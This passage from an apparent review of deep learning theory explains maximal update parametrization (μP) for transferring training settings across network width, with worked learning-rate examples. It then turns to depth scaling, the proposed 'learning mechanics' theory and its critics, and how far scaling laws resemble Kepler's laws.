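Theory has helped most clearly with the choice of training settings. Maximal update parametrization (μP), which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021, is a set of rules for changing those settings as a network gets wider, so that a developer can tune a small model and transfer the result to a large one.

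Each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all m units in the layer before. At the start of training the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and the sum grows only as √m. Making the variance of the initial weights proportional to 1/m removes this growth. Training updates, however, tend to push the sum in the same direction, so their combined effect grows as m. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. The learning rate of the hidden layers therefore has to fall as 1/m, or each step will change a wide network too much.

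Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the full set of μP rules for changing a network's width. Suppose a network 512 units wide trains best with a learning rate of 0.003. For a network 16 times as wide (8,192 units), μP keeps 0.003 in the first and last layers and uses about 0.00019 for the hidden weights. It also divides the variance of the hidden layers' initial weights by 16, multiplies their weight decay by 16 and divides the network's output by 16.

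As Simon and colleagues explain, the rules come from studying infinitely wide networks. Any way of scaling the settings that lets such a network learn stably either keeps its features fixed during training or lets them keep changing. Most tasks require the features to change, and μP is the scaling that allows this.

This theory predicts that the best base learning rate should hardly depend on width. In 2022, Yang and colleagues trained transformers of several widths on WikiText-2. With standard settings, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, but with μP it stayed nearly constant.

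μP doesn't predict a loss or an exponent. It helps a forecaster by keeping badly chosen settings from distorting the curve, which is part of what went wrong in the 2020 scaling study. It was also the scheme with which Barkeshli and colleagues measured an exponent for size of 0.50 instead of 0.35. Lavie and colleagues add another use. In one study, compute-optimal models trained with μP had strikingly similar loss curves at every scale, so a run that departs from the pattern early probably has a fault.

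The method has several limits:

- The small model should train on the same data as the large one, which usually means training it far longer than is compute-optimal.
- It has to be wide enough, and about 500 units is often sufficient.
- Nothing guarantees that the transferred settings are the best ones, and sometimes they aren't, though experiments generally find that small changes to them don't help.
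- Standard parametrization can also transfer settings if each layer has its own learning rate, so μP isn't the only route.

The theory also doesn't fully explain why transfer works. It describes infinitely wide networks, but the width of a real network is far smaller than the size of its data set. Transfer works only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that they do, but no complete explanation yet.

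Depth is less settled, and it may affect the exponents. Simon and colleagues describe two ways of scaling down each layer's contribution in a network with ℓ layers. Multiplying by 1/ℓ makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer, while multiplying by 1/√ℓ makes it change randomly. In Liu and Gore's theory, layers that follow a smooth path should give a depth exponent of 3 instead of 1. Lavie and colleagues' recipe uses 1/ℓ. If networks trained this way do follow a smooth path, their excess loss from limited depth should fall much faster, which would mean that a training rule had changed an exponent. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, though doing so would be a good way to challenge both accounts.

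### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues expect results like μP to develop into a mathematical theory of how training changes a network, which they call learning mechanics. The theory would predict averages such as the loss, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They think it can solve ten problems within a decade, including predicting scaling exponents in advance.

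They answer several objections. To the objection that capable people have searched for such a theory for decades without finding it, they reply that large networks have only recently given theorists much to measure, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took decades too. To the objection that theorists understand only networks far simpler than language models, they reply that partial theories are already useful, citing scaling laws and μP. Scaling laws are a weak example, since the ones developers use came from fits to data, not from theory, and μP is a much better one.

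Others say that researchers need a theory of data, not of networks, while Simon and colleagues think they need both. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Quick paper review*, a critical review of their paper, doubts that the theory of data is ready, saying that it can describe the structure of training data but doesn't yet yield claims that are easy to falsify. That's a fair description of much of the field, though Cagnetta and colleagues' formula is an exception.

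The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is useful now, that people working with AI will probably make the breakthroughs, and that human oversight will need a theory people can read. *Quick paper review* describes this as their weakest answer, largely because its author is less convinced than they are that current theory is useful.

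It is also unclear whether there are stable laws to explain. Lavie and colleagues warn that exponents can depend on how researchers preprocess the data and on whether the network's features change during training. They add that even the power-law form may be an artifact of fits that allow too few alternatives. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) accepts clear scaling laws only for validation loss as a function of model size and data, with the data distribution held fixed. More compute helps in many other settings, such as when a model is given longer to think, but the post objects to calling those trends laws on the same evidence.

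### How far the Kepler comparison goes

Simon and colleagues' comparison of scaling laws with Kepler's laws is historically fair. Astronomers made good forecasts from Kepler's laws while the only explanation for them was wrong, so today's conflicting theories are no reason to discard the scaling curves.

The comparison with Kepler's third law is less secure for the exponents. Kepler's exponents are the same for every planet and for Jupiter's moons, and only the constant depends on the central body. Scaling laws would have the same structure if Liu and Gore are right that new data and designs change only the coefficients. If the exponents also vary with the corpus and the training recipe, a fitted exponent is more like one planet's measured period, which applies only to that planet, than like the third law.

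The two problems also differ in that Newton had to infer the law of force from the motions, whereas deep learning researchers wrote the rule for each training step themselves. They can record every weight and, unlike astronomers studying the Sun, repeat the experiment with other data. But they lack a way to derive one smooth curve from billions of small adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison with the ideal gas law seems closer for that reason, although gas molecules are nearly identical and nobody has an equally simple description of text.
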